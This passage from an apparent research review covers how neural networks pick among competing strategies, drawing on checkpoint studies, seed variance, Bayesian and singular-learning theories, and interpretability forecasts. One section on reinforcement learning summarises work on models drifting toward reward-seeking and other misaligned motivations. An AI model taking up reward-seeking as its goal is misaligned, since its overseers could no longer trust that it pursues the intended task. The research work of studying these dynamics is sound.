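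Before the final session, the blocked group had solved 110 inversion problems out of 140, and the mixed group 70 out of 140. The blocked group's greater misuse could therefore come from the higher proportion of inversion problems or simply from more practice with them. A third group that solved 110 inversion problems and 110 of the other kind would help separate these explanations.

### What dense testing does to the learner

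Flynn and colleagues list several drawbacks of the method. Repeated tests bore children, who may lose motivation or drop out. The studies take a lot of time and labour, and produce so much data that researchers can struggle to draw simple conclusions. A more basic problem is that each test is also practice, so researchers need a control group to find out how much of the change the tests caused.

Siegler and Jenkins's study shows how serious this problem can be. Children ordinarily begin counting up at 5 or 6, but earlier research had shown that four-year-olds can learn it with extensive practice, which the study's 30 sessions provided. In the 1995 article *Microgenetic Study of Change*, Kuhn asks how far such studies reveal the natural process of change. Children tested this often may no longer behave like the untested children whom the forecast is supposed to cover.

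### Checkpoints as a record

Researchers can usually test a network during training without affecting what it learns. They save a copy of the network, called a *checkpoint*, and give it thousands of conflict inputs without changing its weights, while the original continues training. They can also repeat the entire run with a different random seed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested nine seeds of a small language model, Pythia-14M, at all 154 of its checkpoints. Researchers can still miss a strategy that appears and disappears between two checkpoints. The tests also affect the outcome if developers use the results to decide when to stop training or what data to add.

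Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, closely tracked people and networks as they learned the same task. In the first experiment, 207 people learned to sort eight cartoon bugs into "good" and "bad". One feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. Each person sorted one bug at a time, with feedback, for 240 trials. The researchers also trained a small network on each person's exact sequence. They then used the answers in each block of 48 trials to work out which strategy each learner was using.

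Some learners saw the exceptions at a constant rate, some mostly late and some mostly early. The total number of times each bug appeared was the same in all three conditions. These are the shares of learners following each strategy in a final test:

| When exceptions appeared | People: simple rule only | People: rule plus exceptions | Networks: simple rule only | Networks: rule plus exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
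| Constant rate | 30.2% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 41.3% |
| Mostly late | 22.2% | 65.3% | 19.4% | 51.4% |
| Mostly early | 56.9% | 19.4% | 58.3% | 29.2% |

The order of training therefore strongly affected who applied the simple rule to the exceptions. The networks resembled people partly because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, noise and rate of random answers to match people's average accuracy. But they used the same settings in all three conditions, so this fitting alone can't explain why order affected the networks. Unlike in the parcel problem, the exceptions were part of the training data.

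The researchers then gave each network another 48 trials with exceptions at the constant rate. The networks that had seen the exceptions early no longer did worse on exceptions than the constant-rate networks. Those that had seen them late kept an advantage of 4 percentage points, down from about 6. The harm from seeing exceptions early was therefore temporary and came from what the networks had seen last, but testing only at the end of the original training would have made it look permanent.

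Networks that learn language can also overuse a broad rule early in training. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, examined checkpoints of transformers trained on an artificial grammar. The networks learned the most general patterns first and applied them too widely, but did so less as training continued.

### Rules that take turns

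Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, used checkpoints to test whether a network settles on a single rule. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions. When an English statement has two auxiliary verbs (such as "does"), the speaker usually forms the question by moving the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training examples, this was always the first auxiliary, so "move the first one" worked equally well. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is a conflict input. The correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the simpler one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

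The researchers trained networks from 50 random seeds on each dataset and tested each network every 2,000 steps, up to 300,000. All the networks reached and kept perfect accuracy on ordinary examples. On conflict inputs, some runs settled at 100% or 0%, while others kept swinging between the two rules. The researchers measured these swings by the average size of the change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose one run scores 40%, 90%, 30%, 80% and 40% at five checkpoints, and another scores 40% every time. The average change is 50 points in the first run and zero in the second, but a test of only the final networks would give 40% for both.

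The training data strongly influenced which rule the networks learned and how stable the runs were. Besides questions, the networks were trained to copy statements, some of which had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinet are here". Without such statements, none of the 50 seeds learned the correct rule. When nearly all the statements were of this kind, most seeds learned it. With a mixture, more runs were unstable, and the stable ones split between the two rules. A forecaster could therefore use the proportion of these statements to estimate how likely each rule was and how much the result would vary between runs.

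The number of distinct grammatical structures in the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than five, training was stable because the networks memorised those structures, but they couldn't extend the correct rule to new ones. With between 5 and 20, the networks were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably settled on the correct rule. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) likewise reports that the diversity of the training data determined the boundary between memorising and generalising in transformers that learned to continue random sequences.

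Adding training data for one rule can also affect whether a network generalises another. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trained transformers on two rules for continuing number sequences. A small amount of data from one rule could stop a network from generalising the other, while a larger amount could help it generalise when it otherwise had too little data. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the effect of a little extra data will grow as developers add more.

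### A strategy that helps its rival

A transformer can use information from its current input and information stored in its weights. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, followed the competition between strategies that rely on each. Each input showed two labeled handwritten characters, then a third for the network to label. The third was always the same kind of character as one of the first two. The network could copy the label of the matching example, which is a form of *in-context learning*. It could also use the label it had learned for that character in training to choose between the two labels shown.

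The researchers swapped the labels so that the two strategies would give different answers. If X had the label 24 throughout training and Y had 25, they showed X with 25 and Y with 24, then asked for X's label. A network that copies the label it was just shown answers 25, while one that relies on memory answers 24. Early in training the networks mostly copied. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and by the end of training the networks relied on memory. So their answer to the same unfamiliar input depended on how long they had trained.

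The two strategies required different things from the attention heads in the first of the network's two layers, so they competed for that layer. But they shared the second layer, and there the slower strategy, memory, helped the faster one, copying. Networks trained on data that only copying could solve learned very slowly, but they learned to copy quickly when the researchers gave them a second layer from a network that had ended up using memory. Once memory had fully formed, copying no longer appeared.

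The researchers summarised this in a small mathematical model. In slightly simplified notation, its loss is

loss = (L₁ + μ) × L₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

Here L₁ is the error of copying and L₂ the error of memory. The list of numbers a stands for the parts that only copying uses, and d for the parts that only memory uses. Both errors also depend on shared parts. The last term penalises the network for keeping a and d together, and α sets the strength of this competition. Copying emerges first because a is shorter than d and so faster to learn. If μ is 0.1 and L₂ is still 1, perfect copying leaves a loss of at least 0.1, whereas perfect memory can bring the loss to zero, so memory eventually takes over. If μ is zero, perfect copying leaves nothing to improve and should last.

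From this record of one training process, the researchers predicted that copying would persist if the data made it work as well as memory. In the original data, the matching example was usually a different drawing of the same character. For a new run, they replaced it with the identical image, which makes matching easier, and copying persisted to the end of training. It also showed no sign of fading in a larger, 12-layer transformer, although fading is much slower at that size.

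### Heuristics that go dormant

A strategy that no longer shows on familiar inputs may still affect how a network handles unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. Every training string was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by counting the brackets or by checking their nesting. The two rules give different answers on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order.

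Most networks roughly followed one of the two rules on the conflict strings. A few followed a third rule, which was to accept any string that began with an opening bracket. This rule gives the wrong answer on half of the incorrect training strings, yet all the networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary data. These few must therefore have used something else on familiar strings and this rule on unfamiliar ones.

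Checkpoints show that many one-layer networks that ended up counting had earlier matched the first-bracket heuristic's accuracy on the conflict strings. The researchers hypothesize that some networks learn the heuristic early and later suppress it only on the kinds of input they train on, which would make it a *vestigial heuristic*. Only one-layer networks trained without weight decay ended up following it. Weight decay is a common technique that keeps shrinking the weights and may remove mechanisms the network no longer needs. The researchers did not directly confirm that the same circuit survived from the early phase.

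A conflict test of the final network would also have exposed the heuristic if someone had thought to include suitable strings. A dense record can help testers choose them. If it shows that a network relied on the first bracket early in training, testers know to try strings that separate this heuristic from the other rules, even if the final network makes no errors on ordinary data.

### How much depends on chance

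Models from different training runs can behave alike on familiar inputs but differently on unfamiliar ones. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with 100 copies of BERT that had the same pretrained weights. They fine-tuned each copy, meaning they trained it further on a particular task, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

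Their accuracy on ordinary examples ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. They differed much more on HANS, the set of conflict inputs described earlier. On sentence pairs that only swap the subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The differences were concentrated in one of HANS's six categories, so chance mattered much more for some conflicts than for others.

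*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among the same 100 networks, those that relied on word overlap and those that did better lie in separate basins. These are low-loss regions of weight settings separated by regions of higher loss. More training of the same kind would therefore probably not move a network from one basin to the other, which would make these networks' strategies more settled than those in Qin and colleagues' unstable runs.

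Chance can also matter much earlier, in pretraining. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 transformers that differed only in their seeds on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each network to compute angles between lines joining cities. The fine-tuning examples used cities either all from the Americas or all from elsewhere, and the test combined the two groups.

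The networks' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the combined groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 reached 30%. Selecting networks by pretraining loss hardly helped, since the tenth with the lowest loss contained just two of the 15. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less, except for networks near the middle of the range. McCoy and colleagues could not make this comparison because all their copies shared one pretrained network.

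Yang and Park also could not trace success to a lucky set of starting weights or data order. When they paired the starting weights and data orders from ten runs in new combinations, a run's original score did not predict how well its weights or its data order would do in a new pairing. Knowing that a set of starting weights had worked well once would therefore have given a forecaster no reason to expect it to work again with the data in another order.

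Chance seems to matter most when a rule is barely learnable. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) trained networks to generate strings that obey a parity rule, which requires an even or odd count within each group of symbols. With groups of six and limited data, some runs began to learn the rule after about 2,000 steps and others only after 20,000. With easier groups of four, all the runs learned it at nearly the same time. Qin and colleagues' intermediate mixtures and Yang and Park's intermediate networks fit the same pattern.

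A handful of seeds can therefore mislead. If 60% of runs learn one rule and 40% another, five runs will all learn the same rule about 9% of the time, and a researcher might conclude that the recipe always produces that rule. Rare outcomes are even easier to miss. At the rate Yang and Park found, ten runs would have a 57% chance of including no network that reached 30%.

Researchers can afford to train a six-layer transformer hundreds of times, but not the largest language models, which may get only one full training run. They can use checkpoints from that run to check whether the model's strategies have stopped changing, but not to measure how often the same training recipe would have produced a different strategy.

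## Theories of which strategy training selects

Developers who can't repeat a training run could still use a theory to predict, from the training set-up, which strategy the network is likely to follow. Most existing theories compare strategies by how well they fit the training data and how hard they are for a network to learn.

### Memorising and generalising

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed collection of D tasks, and call D the *task diversity*. In one of their three settings, each task is an urn with its own mix of balls, and the network predicts the next ball from the previous draws from that urn. The other two involve fitting a linear function to noisy examples and labelling an item that appeared earlier in the sequence.

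Wurgaft and colleagues compare the network with two ideal strategies. The *memorising predictor* uses the proportions of the training urns. It calculates how probable it is that the balls came from each urn, then averages the urns' proportions, weighted by those probabilities. The *generalising predictor* uses only the general process for making urns, and estimates the mix from the balls seen so far. If there are two colours and every mix is equally likely, its probability for red is (red balls seen + 1) / (all balls seen + 2).

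Suppose there are two training urns, one 20% red and the other 80%. After drawing red, red and blue, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 68% and the generalising predictor gives it 60%. If the balls came from the 80% urn, the memorising predictor is closer. Now suppose 60 of 100 balls drawn from a new urn are red. The memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 80% urn and gives red a probability of 80%, while the generalising predictor gives it 60%.

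To see which strategy a trained network resembled, the researchers measured the distance d between its predictions h and those of the two predictors, M and G:

relative distance = ½ [ 1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M) ]

This measure is 0 for a network that matches the generalising predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorising predictor. The networks memorised with few tasks and generalised with many. With an intermediate number, they generalised first and memorised later, much as the character-labelling networks described above copied labels first and relied on memory later.

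The theory treats the network's output as a weighted average:

prediction = p × M + (1 − p) × G

Here p is the probability that an ideal Bayesian learner would assign to the memorising predictor after the same training. This account sums the predictors' outputs using weights that depend on the training and not on the input, so it could not describe a network that memorises on some inputs and generalises on others.

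### Trading fit against complexity

A simplified case shows how p changes. Suppose the memorising predictor's loss is lower by 0.01 nats per example (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms), but the predictor is more complex by 50 nats. By Bayes' rule, the log odds in its favour after N examples are

0.01 × N − 50

which reaches zero at 5,000 examples. The weight p is 12% after 4,800 examples, 50% after 5,000 and 88% after 5,200. Before that, the generalising predictor has nearly all the weight, although it fits the training data less well.

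Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for the log odds has the same two parts:

η(N, D) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is now the amount of training, and ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss minus the memorising predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The weight p is 1 / (1 + e^−η).

The exponent 1 − α makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. Wurgaft and colleagues derive it from the observation that a network's loss falls as a power of the amount of data, so later examples change the network less. If α is 0.5 and γ is 1, the break-even point rises from 5,000 examples in the simplified case to 25 million. Doubling the complexity penalty would then quadruple the break-even point, instead of doubling it as in the simplified case.

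The complexity of a predictor is, in principle, the length of the shortest program that implements it. No one can calculate that length in general, so the researchers compressed the code and data for each predictor with several compression tools and used the smallest result. The exponent β converts program length into difficulty for a transformer. If the memorising predictor takes 10,000 bits and the generalising one takes 1,000, their complexity penalties differ by 6,238 nats when β is 1 and by 47 when β is 0.5.

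The researchers fitted α, β and γ, which theory does not determine, to the predictions of trained networks at some combinations of N and D, then used the formula to predict the rest. The average fit was close in all three settings: an R² of 0.97 for linear regression, 92% agreement for classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. A developer would therefore need some training runs before using the formula, but could then forecast the results of runs with different amounts of data or numbers of tasks.

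Higher task diversity delays memorising in two ways. The memorising predictor has more tasks to store, which makes it more complex, and its advantage in fit shrinks as the collection of tasks comes to resemble the full range. If the complexity penalty doubles to 100 nats and the advantage halves to 0.005, the simplified break-even point rises fourfold, to 20,000 examples. With α at 0.5, it rises sixteenfold, to 400 million. If the two predictors become nearly identical on the training data, the network may keep generalising however long training continues.

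In the urn setting, the time at which networks switched did rise more than proportionally with diversity, and it mostly matched the formula, though the last two switches deviated. Wurgaft and colleagues link these deviations to their schedule for reducing the step size, whose effect seemed to fade late in training. They also confirmed that behaviour changes fastest near the break-even point. Forecasting is harder there, because a small error in any of the terms can reverse the prediction.

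Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell as width grew. But the detailed fits cover only sequences like those in training. Wurgaft and colleagues call the extension to out-of-distribution sequences an important next step. Anyone who uses the formula to forecast behaviour on a new urn therefore assumes the network will keep the same weights there.

### Four strategies and a race between circuits

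Gibson and colleagues studied a similar task with four candidate strategies. They trained transformers to continue sequences generated by Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, with fixed probabilities. Each training collection contained K chains.

A *1-point* strategy uses only how often each state occurs in the sequence, while a *2-point* strategy also uses which state follows which. If A and B have strictly alternated and the last state was B, a 1-point strategy gives A about a 50% chance of coming next, and a 2-point strategy gives it nearly 100%. Either kind of strategy can estimate the probabilities from the sequence (1-Gen and 2-Gen) or recognise one of the K training chains and recall its probabilities (1-Mem and 2-Mem).

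Gibson and colleagues compared the network with each predictor using

D = ½ × (average KL on training chains) + ½ × (average KL on new chains)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Including new chains helps to separate memorising from generalising. When K was large, however, the early networks resembled both 1-Gen and 1-Mem, because both predictors gave nearly equal probabilities to all the states. Measurements of what the attention heads attended to broadly agreed with the distances.

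The networks went through distinct phases:

| Number of training chains | Sequence of strategies |
|---|---|
| Below a first threshold, K₁\* | 1-Gen, then 1-Mem, then gradually 2-Mem |
| Between K₁\* and a second threshold, K₂\* | 1-Gen, then abruptly 2-Gen, then 2-Mem |
| Above K₂\* | 1-Gen, then abruptly 2-Gen, which appears to last |

Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to a race between circuits. Above it, the time 2-Gen takes to appear does not depend on K. They attribute the second threshold to limited storage, because above it the network can no longer reliably encode and retrieve the training chains. They inferred the second threshold from how long 2-Gen lasted, which grew roughly as 1/(K₂\* − K)², so halving the distance to the threshold makes the generalising phase about four times as long. The claim that this phase lasts indefinitely above the second threshold is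 a hypothesis, because no experiment can train a network forever.

The two accounts give different reasons for lasting generalisation. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, memorising eventually replaces generalising wherever it still fits better, even at high diversity, where they observed a slow drift towards memorising. In Gibson and colleagues' account, a network without enough capacity never starts memorising. A developer would need to know which account applies before counting on a generalising strategy to last through much longer training.

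Speed of learning has an exact formula in one simple class of networks. A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear functions. Levine describes a result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli for suitably chosen starting weights: the network learns each independent pattern in the data separately. With two layers, the learned amount a of a pattern of strength s follows

τ × da/dt = 2a(s − a)

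where τ sets the time scale. Starting from a = 0.001, a pattern of strength 2 is half learned at 1.9τ and one of strength 1 at 3.5τ. The stronger pattern controls the output in between, although the network will eventually learn both. Levine lists the extension of such exact accounts to the nonlinear networks used in practice as an open problem.

### Simplicity measured by volume

Wurgaft and colleagues measure complexity by the length of a program. *Singular learning theory* instead uses the volume of the region of weight settings that implement a solution almost perfectly. This volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ as the permitted error ε shrinks. A smaller exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, means that near-perfect settings are more plentiful.

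Suppose two weights, a and b, each range from −1 to 1. If the loss is a² + b², only 0.008% of settings have a loss below 0.0001, because both weights must be close to zero. That share rises to 5.6% when the loss is a²b², since only one weight needs to be close to zero and the other can vary freely. A weight in a real network can have the same freedom when another weight is zero and removes its effect.

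Sumio Watanabe proved that an ideal Bayesian learner assigns an increasing share of probability to the solutions with the smallest λ as data accumulate. Between two solutions that fit equally well, the odds favoring the one with the smaller λ grow roughly as n raised to the difference in λ, where n is the number of examples. If λ is 2 for one solution and 3 for the other, 1,000 examples give odds of about 1,000 to 1 for the first, ignoring constant factors.

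This would predict the winning strategy if gradient descent behaved like the ideal learner, but Levine calls whether it does a central open question. Levine also points out that the theory favours any solution with a small λ, including an unintended shortcut. Researchers can estimate λ for a trained network by sampling settings near its weights, but by then training has already selected a strategy. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, an earlier study based on this theory arrived at a similar formula for the odds between memorising and generalising, but its analysis was only qualitative because it had no direct way to estimate the two predictors' complexities.

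### The theorem about linear policies

Levine's coin problem is to find the probability that a network trained with the coin at the right-hand end will follow "move right" when the coin is elsewhere. A linear policy multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. According to the theorem, which strategy such a policy follows depends on how the input is encoded, not on the random starting weights.

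An invented encoding with two numbers shows why. The first number is always 1. The second is s if the coin is to the right of the agent and −s if it is to the left. A positive score means "move right". In training, the coin is always on the right, so every input is (1, s) and every correct action is "right". Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a positive multiple of (1, s) to the weights, and after training the weights are

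w = w₀ + k × (1, s)

where w₀ stands for the starting weights and k keeps growing for as long as training continues. When the coin is on the left, the input is (1, −s), and the score is

w₀ · (1, −s) + k × (1 − s²)

The first term, which comes from the starting weights, stays fixed, while the second grows without limit unless s is exactly 1. After long training, the policy therefore moves right, away from the coin, if s is 0.5, and left, to the coin, if s is 2. The two policies learned from the same episodes, and only the scale of one number differs. This is an extreme case of availability, because both rules have the same predictivity in the training data.

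If some training episodes put the coin on the left, "move right" no longer fits all the data. For any s above zero, enough training in this example produces a policy that goes to the coin. With richer encodings, or if training stops early, the result may not be this simple.

With a middle layer of nonlinear units, the analysis can no longer rely on a single fixed direction. Changes to the weights into a unit depend on the weights out of it, and vice versa, so the starting weights can affect which rule each unit helps to carry out. According to Levine, the standard mathematical idealisations of infinitely wide networks still follow the linear result if certain assumptions about their convergence hold. Whether finite networks do too is an open question. McCoy and colleagues and Yang and Park both found large differences between random seeds, which suggests that a theory based only on the encoding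 would miss much of what happens in finite networks.

### Selection by reward

In reinforcement learning, the network produces outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, without giving the network correct answers to imitate. Levine notes that an agent trained this way often does not adopt reward as its goal, and says that a theory that could predict an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance.

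The *behavioural selection model* is an informal attempt at a theory of which strategy training selects. It predicts that a pattern of thought becomes more common the more it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected. It also predicts that the result depends on how likely the pattern was at the start of training. This resembles Bayesian updating, with reward in place of fit to the data.

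*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes under selection. If traits pass on unchanged and copies are made in proportion to reward, it reads

change in average trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a table, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1, with or without a table, while incorrect answers earn 0. Answers with a table are correct 60% of the time and the rest 50%. The covariance between having a table and reward is 0.016, and the average reward is 0.52, so after one round the share of answers with a table rises by 0.016/0.52, or 3.1 points, to 23.1%. After ten rounds with the same success rates, the share is 61%.

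The paper trained a small artificial policy in which a hidden quality determined the reward and a separate trait was only correlated with it. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that appeared in no output could not change. The equation reproduced the observed changes, but a forecaster can't measure the covariances of a run that hasn't happened yet. Predicting the whole course of training would also require predicting how those covariances will change.

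Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several training pipelines and models. They want to compare competing arguments about these pressures on a common measure, and to find the causes of misaligned traits so that AI developers can act on them.

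*Physics of RL*, a post presenting a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A simplified calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 updates. In each environment, a local heuristic competes with a general strategy, such as seeking reward, that starts out a million times less likely, a disadvantage of 13.8 in log strength. Each update adds 0.1 to the log strength of that environment's heuristic and 0.05 to that of the general strategy. With one environment, the heuristic ends at 100 and the general strategy at 50 − 13.8 = 36.2. With ten environments of 100 updates each, every heuristic reaches only 10, while the general strategy still reaches 36.2 because updates in every environment strengthen it.

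In the more developed model in *Physics of RL*, enough diversity of environments lets reward-seeking dominate, however low its initial probability. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when diversity and initial probability are both on logarithmic scales. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that this depends on updates in one environment transferring to the others. In the calculation above, if the general strategy kept only what it gained in each environment separately, it would end at 5 − 13.8 = −8.8 in each of the ten and lose everywhere. The comment adds that explicit reasoning about reward may help a system improve faster, even if it earns little at first, and the model allows for this second advantage.

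The calculation also assumes that a strategy gains from every update, however rare it is. A real model has to produce the strategy before training can reward it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point about motivations, since exploration determines which of them the reward function evaluates. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* emphasises the state of the model before reinforcement learning begins, along with "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which strategies that are already common gain the most. If these effects are strong, greater variety may never bring out a general strategy that starts at one in a million. The evidence on real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a drift towards reward-seeking, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not replicate it in the open model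 Olmo 3.

### Knowing the candidates in advance

These theories can only compare candidate strategies that someone has already listed. Wurgaft and colleagues could write down both of their predictors exactly, because they had designed the tasks. They say that other predictors, such as always giving the average answer, stopped describing their networks very early in training. They also expect that their theory could easily be extended to four predictors by adding a choice between 1-point and 2-point statistics.

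If the list of strategies is too short, a theory may be unable to match the network's predictions, as the alternating sequence of A and B shows. Suppose a theory includes only the two strategies that use pairs, and that A and B also alternate in the training chain that 2-Mem recognises. Both strategies then give A nearly a 100% chance, and so does any weighted average of them. A network in the early 1-Gen phase gives about 50%, which the formula cannot produce with any values of α, β and γ. This mismatch would be obvious on familiar data, but it would be undetectable there if the missing strategy agreed with a listed one throughout training and differed only on new inputs.

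A forecaster also needs to know how complex each candidate strategy is for the network, because a strategy that can be written as a short program may still be hard for a network to learn. "Sort by shape" and "sort by colour" are about equally short, and making the camera record colour on a larger scale barely changes either length. Yet Hermann and colleagues found that such scaling can change which feature a network relies on. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch as a crucial limitation of their work. They suggest instead measuring how many parameters a particular architecture effectively uses to carry out a solution, which would bring their account closer to singular learning theory.

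Reinforcement learning poses a similar difficulty because many motivations may earn the same reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that training selects for as strongly as possible, and that some training techniques may select for aligned motivations almost as strongly. Reward then can't distinguish the candidates, so predicting which one the network will learn depends on their initial probabilities, which no one knows how to measure well.

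Even a complete list may not be enough to predict what a network learns. Small networks that learn addition on a clock with p hours build their answers from waves of particular frequencies. If p is prime, renumbering the hours can turn any of these frequencies into any other, so all of them fit equally well and are equally complex. More generally, Levine notes that networks trained on the multiplication tables of finite groups use different components from one random seed to the next. The best possible forecast from the training recipe is then the probability of each combination of components. Levine lists calculating these probabilities, as a function of network width and weight decay, as an open problem.

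## Forecasts from a network's internals, checked on unseen inputs

After training, a forecaster can examine a network's internals for signs of the strategy it learned. Most studies of network internals test an explanation by patching or ablation. A few researchers have instead used the internals to predict how networks will behave on unfamiliar inputs, and then scored the predictions.

### Counting, nesting and the first bracket

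Li and colleagues did this with their 270 bracket-judging transformers. This is how the counting rule, the nesting rule and the first-bracket heuristic judge four short strings:

| String | Type | Counting | Nesting | First bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Training | accept | accept | accept |
| ((() | Training | reject | reject | accept |
|)( | Conflict | accept | reject | accept |
| )(() | Conflict | accept | reject | reject |

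The test used 1,000 conflict strings. A network that checks nesting rejects them all and scores 100%, while one that counts brackets accepts them all and scores 0%. The first-bracket heuristic scores about 55%, because about 55% of the strings begin with a closing bracket.

When the researchers grouped the networks by their answers, they found a cluster for each rule and concluded that networks follow rules categorically. The one-layer networks fit this description well, since 61 of the 90 scored exactly 0% and 18 followed the first bracket. The deeper networks fit it less well. Of the 90 with three layers, 20 scored below 10%, 13 scored at least 90%, and the other 57 fell in between. For many of these networks, a forecast of "nesting" can only mean that the network will reject most badly nested strings.

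The 18 first-bracket networks gave nearly identical answers to individual strings, so they were not guessing, although their score of 55% alone could easily have suggested it. All 18 came from the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. The checkpoint evidence that their heuristic is vestigial rests mostly on overall scores, because the researchers could check individual answers at only five saved checkpoints. At those checkpoints, one-layer networks that scored about 55% almost always followed the first bracket, but deeper networks sometimes scored the same without following it.

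### Signs of nesting on familiar strings

Each network outputs its answer at a marker that ends the string. At that marker, each attention head assigns every earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head copies from it. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose weights reflect nesting. A string is badly nested if closing brackets outnumber opening ones at any point from left to right. In "()))", the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones is 1, 0, −1 and −2 at the four positions, so the last two positions are violations.

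A head with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 on this string separates the violations from the other positions, and so does a head with the opposite pattern. The researchers call a head a *hierarchical head* if its weights do this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. They predicted that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule on conflict strings.

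Of the two- and three-layer networks with a hierarchical head, 96% rejected more than half of the conflict strings, but only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head. Finding the head is strong evidence that a network checks nesting, while not finding it is much weaker evidence that the network doesn't. Other research shows that a transformer can check nesting with almost uniform attention.

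The researchers also tested forecasts on networks they had held back. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen network that follows nesting above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Basis of forecast | Held-out networks chosen at random | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
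| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random splits, the forecaster had results from 150 networks and predicted the other 120. Depth, number of heads and weight decay gave the best forecasts, with no information from inside the networks. In the harder test, the researchers held back all 30 networks that shared a depth and a level of weight decay. Forecasts from these training settings fell almost to chance, while those from attention lost some accuracy but remained useful. Examining the internals therefore helped most when the forecaster had no results from networks with the same combination of depth and weight decay.

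The general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, although they don't measure nesting. But using them required fitting a statistical model to networks whose answers to conflict strings were already known. A person could guess what a hierarchical head means without those answers.

Training settings can't help predict which strategy a network will follow when every network has the same settings. This was the case for 79 six-layer transformers that differed essentially only in their random seeds. They were trained on the question-forming task described earlier, in which the correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. The researchers looked for an attention head in the first three layers that put more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the question began. They counted a network as having one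 if a head did this on at least 80% of familiar sentences, and 59 networks qualified.

The reported rates imply that about 45 of these 59 networks mostly followed the main-clause rule on conflict sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. A forecaster who had not looked inside a network would have given it a 67% chance of following the rule. Finding the head raises that chance to 76%, and not finding it lowers it to 40%. On held-out networks, the AUROC was 0.76.

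### A predictive head that hinders the rule

To test whether hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns in the bracket networks by making every head spread its attention evenly.

The effect depended on the type of head. *Violation-detecting* heads give more weight to violations. *Sign-matching* heads do so only if the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise give more weight to the positions that aren't violations. A conflict string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last bracket is never a violation. In "())(", only the third bracket is a violation, so a sign-matching head gives more weight to the other three.

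After the ablation, networks with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting conflict strings, as expected. Networks with sign-matching heads became better at it, so these heads interfere with the nesting rule even though networks that have them are more likely to follow it. The researchers doubt that sign-matching heads are left over from early training, because the heads are more common in networks trained with weight decay. They suggest that the heads either are a side effect of learning to check nesting or malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

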